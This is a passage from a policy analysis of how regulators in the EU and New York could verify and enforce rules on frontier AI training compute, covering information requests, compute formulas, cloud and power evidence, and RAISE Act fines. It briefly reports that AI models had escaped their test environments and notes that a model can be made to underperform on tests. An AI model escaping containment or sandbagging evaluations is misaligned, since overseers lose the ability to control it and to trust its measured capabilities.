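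If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. Under its July 2026 regulation, the European Commission can access the source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and can have any access the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Such an evaluation can establish the model's capabilities, and so support a designation, but it provides much less evidence of how many operations the developer used to train the model.

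Under Article 93, the European Commission can also ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The compliance clause omits Article 52, so the Commission has no obvious way to order a company to file an overdue notice. It could instead designate the model on its own initiative or fine the provider. The power to request a model's withdrawal is not tied to a particular article, but using it over a late notice would be hard to defend as proportionate.

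Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement. If he is right, late notices may lead to no formal action, because the power to issue such orders doesn't clearly cover them.

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. Refusing an information request is a ground for a fine, so a case can go from the first request to a fine without an evaluation. When a risk of serious damage makes a case urgent, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, though a missing notice alone would hardly qualify.

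Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can also see the Commission's file, but only outside lawyers and experts can see the confidential material. If fined, the provider can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court may also increase it.

The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the period starts only when it stops. A request for information, a request for model access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, normally up to a limit of ten years. A provider that withholds a notice can't safely wait out the deadline, because the Commission could treat the breach as continuing until the notice arrives.

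### The first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office first used them to send requests for information, probably on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the first use of the powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

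Mondaq describes two sets of questions. The first went to some of the most advanced developers and covered safety and security, specifically how they protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate the models and how they monitor them after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. These companies were asked to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

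None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. Mätzler comes closest, observing that the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. A provider can hardly do that without estimating its compute, but it can do so without giving the regulator the figure. Providers of systemic-risk models also received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers safety and security.

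The AI Office headed each letter "Simple request for information", but a reply probably isn't voluntary. Under the rules for certain AI systems, according to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. For model providers, Article 91 doesn't distinguish simple requests from other requests. It requires providers to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't.

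In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, linked the requests to recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It noted that the requests did not in themselves establish a breach.

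Mätzler was still writing about these first requests on 2 December. None of this coverage reports that the Commission has formally evaluated a model, requested a corrective measure or imposed a fine under Article 101. It also mentions no action over a late Article 52 notice, so it is unclear how severely the Commission would treat one.

The AI Office has reasons to choose its cases carefully. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Erben and colleagues would reduce its workload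 by raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because they think 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

The Commission also faces political pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Touzet's organisation and others urged the Commission to use its AI penalties anyway, arguing that the system's credibility depends on them. A late notice would be easier to investigate than poor safety testing, provided it is clear when the two weeks began. But the Commission has left that starting point open to argument, and it would have to defend any fine for missing the deadline.

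## Checking whether a reported compute figure is true

To prove that a reported figure is false, an official needs a second figure, or at least evidence that conflicts with the first. Chapter 6 of Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre explains how the EU could get either. It starts with calculations from the developer's own documents, then covers evidence held by others, such as cloud companies and employees.

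### Two formulas

The number of operations in a training run depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Developers measure size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four. The total is therefore

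*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the training compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. In some models, known as mixtures of experts, each token passes through only part of the model, and *P* then counts only the parameters in use.

The other formula ignores the model and looks at the machines:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip and *U* its utilisation, the share of that speed it reaches. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Both formulas appear in the annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which let a provider use either.

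Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient test case because all the inputs are public. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. According to Lockwood's *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes, Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation from the model is

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

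which matches the training budget in Meta's paper.

For the hardware, the model card on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page gives 30.84 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, which covers both *N* and *L*. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Meta put its utilisation at about 40% during the main phase of pre-training. The calculation is

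(30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware-based figure is about 16% higher than the model-based one. Part of the gap arises because the factor of six leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. When Erben and colleagues include it, the model-based figure rises to 4.06 × 10^25. An average utilisation of 37% instead of 40% would account for the rest of the gap.

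An official can easily get the hardware figure wrong even when the developer reports honestly. The same model card gives a total of 39.3 million hours, but that covers three models, and using it by mistake would give 5.6 × 10^25. The H100 is also twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so an official who looked up the wrong speed would double the estimate. Utilisation is the least certain input. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which for Llama would give 5.5 × 10^25, or 45% more than the figure from the model.

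Few developers publish enough for an outsider to repeat this exercise. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that among the developers that had recently released reasoning models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. They recommend parts of Meta's paper as an example of what a developer should send the Commission, but even that paper lacks full information on the training data and an exact timeline. For a closed model, outsiders have to guess most of the inputs. The AI Office can ask the developer for them, and the developer will have them because companies keep accounts of spending this large on chips.

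### What a comparison can catch

Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates, or any mismatch with the developer's other disclosures, as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then demand the inputs.

A tenfold threshold for raising an alarm is very generous. According to earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite, honest estimates by the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, and a comparison across 23 estimates found a typical difference of about 1.4 times. Erben and colleagues don't explain why the threshold should be five times the largest honest gap.

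A much smaller lie is enough to avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties. Meta trained a Llama model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer reported a run of that size as 0.9 × 10^25, the figure would be below the threshold but only about fourfold too low. The tenfold test would not flag the report, even if the official obtained an honest second estimate. It would also miss any run up to 9 × 10^25 FLOP that was reported as 0.9 × 10^25. A threefold test would catch the false report of the Llama-sized run and should rarely flag an honest one.

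The study also recommends combining the two estimates into a single figure with the harmonic mean, a kind of average that lies closer to the smaller number. This makes no practical difference for the honest Llama estimates. But if one estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 and the other is 0.9 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is about 1.5 × 10^25, while an ordinary average would be 2.35 × 10^25. The harmonic mean is an odd choice for a regulator worried mainly about under-reporting, and it would be safer to use the higher estimate until the developer explains the gap.

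The European Commission requires much greater accuracy than this test does. Its guidelines accept any estimation method, as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider must also document its method, assumptions and remaining uncertainty. If a developer reports 3.8 × 10^25, the true figure should lie between about 2.7 and 4.9 × 10^25, a range that includes both Llama estimates. If it reports 0.9 × 10^25, the true figure should be no more than 1.17 × 10^25. The developer in the example would therefore pass the tenfold test easily despite being far outside the Commission's margin.

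The 30% margin could provide a better test. Suppose a developer has two estimates of the same run, *A* and *B*, and *B* is higher. If both meet the standard, the true figure is at most 1.3 × *A* and at least 0.7 × *B*, so *B* can't be more than about 1.86 times *A*. If the ratio is larger, at least one estimate is outside the margin, and the AI Office has a good reason to ask which. The two Llama figures differ by a factor of 1.16 and would pass. However, the guidelines don't require a second estimate, so the AI Office would have to request one.

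A gap of that size would justify questioning the provider, but hardly a fine. The words "best judgement" protect a provider that made an honest mistake, particularly if it had to estimate before training ended. The margin also makes the duty to notify unclear just below the threshold. A developer that reports 0.8 × 10^25 may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, and the annex doesn't specify whether it should then notify the Commission.

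Two estimates can also agree because both leave out the same compute. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the compute it uses to generate private synthetic data, including data it throws away. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude this compute. A developer that followed their approach and applied both formulas to the main training run alone could produce two matching figures that were both too low under the Commission's rules. An official therefore has to establish what the figures cover before comparing them.

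A developer that falsifies the inputs consistently will pass any comparison of totals, but each input also has to be believable. If the developer in the example reported its true 30.84 million chip-hours, a total of 0.9 × 10^25 would imply a utilisation of 8%, well under the usual range. If it reported the true number of parameters, it would have to claim only 3.7 trillion tokens. Meta's paper describes 405 billion parameters as roughly the best size for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25, so an expert would wonder why anyone had trained such a large model with a quarter of that budget.

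The Commission can check one of these inputs, the number of parameters, for itself, because its evaluators can access a model's weights. The weights don't record the number of training tokens, so the official still depends on documents from the developer or somebody else for that figure and for chip-hours.

### Evidence from outside the developer

The main sources of outside evidence differ in what they can prove and in how much of a company's private business they expose.

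| Evidence | What it can prove | Who holds it | Cost in confidentiality | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Roughly how much work a site's chips could have done | Developers, data-centre operators, electricity suppliers | Low: shows activity at a site, but nothing about the model's design | Meters do; reliable detection of AI training does not |
| Cloud records | How many chips a customer had, of what type and for how long | Cloud companies | Moderate: shows the scale and timing of a customer's projects | The records do; a clear EU power to collect them does not |
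| Maps of large clusters | The most compute an owner could have used | Owners, chip sellers, governments with satellites | Low with public sources, high with surveillance | In part, from public announcements |
| Whistleblowers | That a figure is false, and possibly who knew | Employees and contractors | High: may expose trade secrets and put the employee at risk | Yes, through the AI Office's reporting tool |
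| Meters on chips | How many operations each chip performed | Chip owners, and whoever may read the meters | Potentially low, if only the count leaves the chip | No working prototype |

Electricity use is the easiest check to try with Llama. The model card gives a maximum power of 700 watts per chip, so 30.84 million chip-hours would use about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. A run of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP on the same chips at the same utilisation would use about 4.4 million kilowatt-hours. An electricity bill could expose a false report of that size.

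An electricity bill could not expose a small misstatement of compute, because it also covers cooling, networking and everything else in the building. If the bill showed 28 million kilowatt-hours and each chip drew 700 watts, an official might infer 40 million chip-hours, or 31 million if the rest of the building used 30% as much electricity as the chips. The official also needs an actual meter reading. The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but a provider can calculate that figure by multiplying its chip-hours by the chips' rated power. The result is the provider's own claim in different units, so comparing it with the reported compute proves very little.

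It is also hard to tell what the electricity was used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical mechanisms and rates power monitoring as ready only for rough detection. Climate simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would trigger false alarms. So electricity use can help an official check a reported figure if they already know where and when the run took place, but it is much less useful for finding a run.

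Cloud records are better evidence because they cover a particular customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies already hold most of the information a regulator needs. They know what they billed for and how the customer used the hardware, and from this they could probably tell whether the work was a large training run and how much compute it took. They couldn't tell which data went into the model without access to the customer's code and files.

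A bill gives the number of chips and the time, so utilisation is the only unknown left in the hardware formula. With Llama's chip-hours, a utilisation of 20% gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 60% gives 6.6 × 10^25. Both are above the EU threshold, so the bill would be enough to reject a report of 0.9 × 10^25 if the customer used the chips only to train one model. The customer could reply that it trained several models, or that it spent half the time running finished models for its users.

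To answer that, the cloud company would have to classify the work. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model, from measurements such as power use and network traffic. That is encouraging, but the customers weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who were. Ansari rates cloud records as usable today, but this rating rests largely on work by Heim and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

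The larger difficulty is that many leading developers have no independent cloud company to ask. Meta trained Llama on its own cluster, so no outside company would have billed it for the compute, and Google owns its cloud business. Heim and colleagues want the same record-keeping duties to apply when a company supplies its own compute. This would give an inspector records to examine, but they would be kept by the company under suspicion.

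Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act gives the Commission authority over cloud records, and expect cloud companies to resist anything that compromises their customers' confidentiality. They suggest that a developer could instead voluntarily ask its cloud company to send the records as proof that the developer's report is correct. An honest developer might agree to this to avoid a longer investigation, while a dishonest one would refuse. The refusal would be a reason for suspicion, but not evidence that the report was false.

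Maps of computing clusters set an upper limit on how much compute an owner could have used. For a company with 2,048 H100 chips, the limit is informative, because at 40% utilisation the company would need about 143 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. For the largest companies, which a regulator most needs to check, the limit is almost no help. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and if it could use all of them on one model at that utilisation, it would pass the threshold in about 20 hours. A report from such a company could be off by a factor of a hundred and still fit within the limit.

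An employee can reveal what the company meant to do, which the other sources can't. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, describes how Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators had found discrepancies in the measurements, but the company gave them technical-sounding explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them about the devices. An AI company could offer similar explanations for a suspicious gap between two estimates, and utilisation would be an obvious one.

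Whistleblowing is a good complement to the calculations but a poor substitute, because a regulator can't schedule it and the people who know the true compute figure may not know what their employer reported. *Certified Safe* recommends considering rewards as well as protection for AI whistleblowers, citing the large sums that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays to people who report financial violations.

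The most direct solution would be a meter on the chip itself. Ansari describes three designs. The first scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which counts down an allowance of authorised computation. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they sit exposed on the chip's surface, with no single barrier around them all. The second places one supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure and may slow the chip down. The third and cheapest reuses counters that engineers built into the H100 for debugging, and Ansari considers it the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

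Ansari suggests starting with the existing counters where companies cooperate and developing the enclosed processor for cases where there is less trust. No working prototype of such a tamper-resistant meter exists, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have it. If development took the full four years, a regulator that began today would wait until well into the 2030s, and older chips would still be in use.

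Even a perfect meter would not produce the figure that EU law requires. It would count every operation, including safety evaluations, failed experiments and calculations that a developer repeats to save memory, all of which the Commission's guidelines let providers leave out. Someone would still have to decide which operations belonged to which model, and the developer's own staff would know the most about that.

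### Runs that nobody declared

None of these comparisons works on an undeclared run, because the official has no reported figure to test. To find such a run, the official has to start with companies that had enough chips, or with models already on the market.

Identity checks by cloud companies would help to find customers with enough chips to reach the legal threshold. A cloud company could keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert at some fraction of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million hours on H100 chips, so the alert might be set at three or four million. Each company sees only its own customers, so someone who rents from several companies, or in several countries, may not trigger an alert at any of them unless the companies share their totals. Ansari considers such checks feasible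 in the near term and coordination between cloud companies the hard part. The checks would not cover developers that own their data centres.

Once a model is public, its benchmark scores can also suggest whether its reported compute is accurate. Erben and colleagues would use them to spot-check models that supposedly fall well below the threshold, and would investigate any model that performed unusually well for its reported compute. These tests reveal no confidential information, since anyone with access to the model can run them.

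Using a model's test scores to check its reported compute would often cast suspicion on the wrong company. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a small company with an efficient method would look just like a large one that underreported. A developer can also deliberately make its model do badly on tests, and outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps for internal use. A high score therefore justifies little more than a request for information.

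Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. *Certified Safe* says that training above the threshold without telling the regulator is perhaps the least concerning way to evade the rules, and rates the problem as shallow on a scale of shallow, blurry and deep. It argues that only a few data centres can support such a run, that identity checks would reveal customers who split their work, and that inspectors could audit the largest sites.

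That confidence depended on laws that were new or didn't exist. The proposal points out that large data centres "are already legally required to report" their location and capacity to the US government, but that duty came from Executive Order 14110 and ended with it. The identity checks were mostly proposals, and the agency that would have done the audits hasn't been created. *Certified Safe* makes a reasonable case that a government could detect large hidden runs if it tried, but it doesn't show that any government can do so now.

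Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to verify that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Ansari credits the revoked American order with showing that reporting by cloud companies is practical, but this seems overstated because BIS got no further than a pilot survey of developers.

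The two works are compatible on the physics. A run with 16,000 chips needs a large building and, at the H100's rated power, about 270,000 kilowatt-hours a day for the chips alone. Such a run is hard to hide from someone who is looking for it and knows what ordinary activity at the site looks like. Ansari's finding matters more for a regulator deciding how much to rely on reports today, because nobody in the EU has the job of looking at those sites systematically.

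Governments can also monitor companies more closely with satellite images, and with infrared cameras that detect heat from undeclared data centres. But Erben and colleagues consider these methods intrusive and would use them only as a last resort, against companies suspected of persistent fraud. The AI Office would therefore need some other reason for suspicion first. For an undeclared run, that would probably be an employee's tip or a model that performs suspiciously well.

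## New York's daily fine and higher cap for repeat violations

From 1 January 2027, New York will be able to fine a large AI developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a required statement, and to seek a higher penalty from a developer that has broken the law before. The abandoned federal rule had neither penalty, and the EU has no clear equivalent of either. But New York doesn't ask developers how much compute they used, so a developer can comply fully without giving officials a compute figure to check.

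The penalties come from the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

### Who has to file, and what

The text published by the New York State Senate sets two tests for a "large frontier developer". The company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, or intend to use that many on a model it is training. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a group can't escape the definition by training its models in a subsidiary that has no revenue.

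The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This prevents a developer from arguing, as it could have under the federal proposal, that pre-training and later reinforcement learning were two separate runs, each below the threshold.

The revenue test excludes a well-funded laboratory with few customers. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, probably before its accountants have finalized its 2027 accounts, and the Act gives it no grace period.

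A company with enough revenue still has to decide whether its models pass the compute threshold. If it calculates 0.95 × 10^26 operations, it files nothing and doesn't have to explain why. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions. That memorandum would help an official check the calculation, but the Act doesn't require a company to write it and gives the office no express power to demand it.

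A large developer must file its disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement lists names and addresses, three contacts for official inquiries, and the developer's owners. An owner is anyone with at least 50% of a listed company, or with at least 5% of a private one now or in the past five years.

Developers must renew their filing every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially. A private developer that takes on an investor with a 6% stake would probably have to file again, but starting a new training run doesn't change any information on the form.

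The office can infer from a filed statement that the developer has passed 10^26 operations at least once, or intends to. It can't tell how many such models the developer has or how far they exceed the threshold. The public report that developers must issue with each new model covers matters such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Neither document has to include a compute figure.

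### Two sets of penalties

The office can impose the daily fine itself, after giving the developer notice and a hearing. The attorney general has to sue, but can seek a much larger penalty.

| | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Missing disclosure statement, false information in it, or an unpaid share of the office's costs | Missing or non-compliant documents, unreported safety incidents, false statements about catastrophic risk, breach of the developer's own safety framework |
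| Procedure | Notice and hearing | Civil lawsuit |
| Amount | $1,000 a day for a missing statement or uncorrected false information, plus any unpaid share | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Does it rise with delay? | Yes | Only if the court treats the delay as making the violation more severe |
| Does it rise with earlier violations? | No | Yes, through the higher cap |

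At $1,000 a day, a full year of fines comes to $365,000. The fines would take about two years and nine months to reach the attorney general's $1 million cap for a first violation, and more than eight years to reach the $3 million cap for repeat violations. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a year of fines would be 0.07% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be about 3%.

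The fine may still be high enough to make developers file the statement. Filing takes little work, and the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so rivals, journalists and employees can notice a missing name. Staying off the list also doesn't spare a developer its share of the office's costs, because the office can recover that share. But a developer might stay off to avoid admitting that it is a large frontier developer, since such developers must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A fine of $1,000 a day could cost a developer less than meeting those requirements.

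The office can impose the daily fine "in addition to any other penalty", so the attorney general might also seek up to $1 million over the same missing statement. The Act lets her sue a large developer that fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document", and a disclosure statement is arguably such a document. A developer would reply that the Act uses a different word, "file", for disclosure statements and gives them their own penalty. If that is right, the developer would owe only the daily fine for a missing statement, plus any share of costs it owes.

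Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report safety incidents and publish basic information about new models. But the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers, so the Act sets no fine for a smaller one that ignores these duties.

### Counting days and violations

For a missing statement, the daily count most naturally starts on the first day that the developer operates without one. The hearing must come before the office imposes the fine, but nothing in the Act delays the count until then. A developer must also renew its statement "whenever" there is a material change. The Act allows 30 days to publish a change to the developer's safety framework but sets no number of days for renewing the statement, so on a literal reading the renewal is late almost immediately.

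The starting date is harder to settle for false information. The fine accrues for each day that a developer "fails to correct" it, and the count could start when the developer filed the statement, when it discovered the error, or when the office pointed the error out. Suppose a developer files a false list of owners on 1 January 2027, the office sends a notice on 1 July 2028, and the developer corrects the list two weeks later. The fine is $561,000 if the count starts at filing, but $14,000 if it starts at the notice.

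The later date is fairer to a developer that made an honest mistake, and the Act doesn't require the office to prove that the false information was deliberate. But it also lets a dishonest developer keep the fine small by waiting for the notice and then correcting the statement. A good rule, which the office has the power to write, would start the count when the developer knew or should have known of the error.

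The attorney general's higher cap raises a different problem, because the Act doesn't define a single violation. Take a developer that owes the state four quarterly summaries of its risk assessments and sends none. A court could set the maximum in at least three ways:

- $1 million, if the silence is one continuing violation;
- $4 million, if each summary is a separate violation but the higher cap applies only after a court has found an earlier one;
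- $10 million, if each summary is a separate violation and the higher cap applies from the second onwards.

The $10 million reading fits the words best, since the Act refers to each "subsequent violation" and doesn't mention an earlier judgment. A developer could argue that a repeat offender is someone who breaks the law again after a warning. The Act also doesn't specify whether the earlier violation must be of the same kind, or whether a daily fine for a missing statement counts as a first violation.

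The law also has no look-back period, although federal campaign-finance regulators use one in their formula for late fines. A developer's late incident report in 2027 could therefore raise the maximum penalty for a different failure in 2047. The court sets the actual penalty according to the severity of the violation, and would probably give little weight to a twenty-year-old lapse. But the higher maximum would give the attorney general more leverage in settlement talks.

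The Act counts affiliates together for revenue but doesn't specify whether they share a record of violations. A group could train its next model in a new subsidiary, which would still be a large developer because of the group's revenue. If that subsidiary broke the law, the group would argue that this was the subsidiary's first violation, reducing the maximum fine from $3 million to $1 million. The attorney general could reply that the Act's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert. The office could at least trace the connection through the ownership list.

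Even lateness can be hard to prove for incident reports. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. As with the EU's two-week deadline, an official has to find out what the company knew and when. National Law Review recommends that staff record when they learned the relevant facts and who assessed them. These records protect a careful company but also provide evidence against one that delays.

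### Operating without a statement

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. This ban keeps the daily fine from working like a fee for staying unregistered, because each day of unregistered operation is unlawful even if the developer pays the fine promptly.

The Act doesn't give the office an express power to shut a model down, but it preserves remedies under other laws. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from persistently acting illegally. For a developer that earns 5% of its $500 million revenue in New York, a court order to stop operating there would put $25 million a year at risk, nearly 70 times the total of a year's daily fines. A judge would probably give the developer a chance to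 file before issuing such an order, and any sensible company would have filed by then.

The ban covers only activity in New York. If a developer trains a model in Texas and hasn't yet used or released it in New York, the Act doesn't apply to that model, even if the run used far more than 10^26 operations. The state might therefore not learn of a very large run until the model reaches New York.

The daily-fine clause also refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. The drafters presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and a court would probably read it that way, but the undefined term gives a developer one more point to argue at the hearing.

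### From the office to the attorney general

The office may share reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments with other government bodies. It must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. Any case she brought would be against the company rather than an individual, so such a referral is not disciplinary.

The sharing clause doesn't mention disclosure statements. The attorney general can see from the public list who has failed to file, but she would need the office's help, or a tip, to learn that a filed statement was false. Reports stay exempt from public-records requests when the office shares them. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending the reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

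On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that her office has encouraged AI workers to come forward as whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could help reveal a hidden training run or a false statement, but Morrison Foerster says that, unlike California's law, the Act has no whistleblower protections. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the unit was still recruiting lawyers in late November.

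### Why the caps fell

The original Act set the caps at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to another Mondaq briefing, it defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Officials would have had to check that spending, which would at least have given them a reason to examine a developer's compute bills.

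Hochul made the changes a condition of her approval, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). She also wanted to match California and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (quoted in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*).

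California's single cap of $1 million per violation explains New York's new cap for a first violation, but not its $3 million cap for repeat violations. Lawmakers seem to have kept the original three-to-one ratio and divided both caps by ten. Hochul's complaint that the duties were vague is a better reason to rewrite the definitions than to cut the fines.

Politics probably played a part too. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. A week before she signed it, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

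The cut greatly weakens deterrence. For the developer in the earlier example, with $500,000 to gain and a one-in-twenty chance of discovery, the old caps meant an expected penalty of up to $500,000 for a first violation, equal to the gain, and up to $1.5 million for a later one. The new caps cut both figures to a tenth. A developer with an earlier violation now has a financial reason to comply only if its chance of discovery is better than one in six, compared with one in sixty under the old cap.

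### Registration, rules and a possible compute figure

The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). The state's AI oversight office had no full-time employee until September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

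The department has also issued guidance requiring developers to send each risk summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to National Law Review. A summary for January to March 2027 would therefore be due by 30 April. This deadline is much clearer than "whenever there is a material change". The National Law Review guide, written after 17 November, cites no formal regulation on how to count violations or daily fines.

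The Act may also face a federal challenge. Trump's order directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in spring 2026 that the New York and California laws could be "prime targets". In late November, Crowell & Moring still expected the Act to take effect on schedule. If a court strikes down one part, a severability clause is meant to keep the rest in force.

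The office could probably require a compute figure in the disclosure statement without new legislation, because the Act says the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The office can also adopt regulations to implement the Act, and may "consider" further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's law doesn't give its agency such broad power.

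A modest requirement, such as reporting estimated total training compute for each frontier model, has a good chance of being upheld in court. Lawmakers kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the office can't tell who is covered without some idea of compute, so the figure is closely connected to administering the Act. A developer could still reasonably object that lawmakers listed the contents of the statement in detail and left compute out, and that they had just replaced a compute-spending test with a revenue test.

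Adding this field would make the disclosure statement close to a compute report. A new run above the threshold would probably be a material change, so the developer would have to renew its statement. A false figure would expose the developer to the daily fine, which would total $730,000 if the figure stood for two years and the count started at filing. A developer that claimed to be below 10^26 would still file nothing, because only large frontier developers have to register.

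The office would also need a way to check the figure. In November, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will help test AI systems independently. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers might notice that a model performs too well for its reported compute, but they couldn't prove the figure false without chip records or cloud bills.

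## Capped fines, outside audits and correction orders in California, Illinois and South Korea

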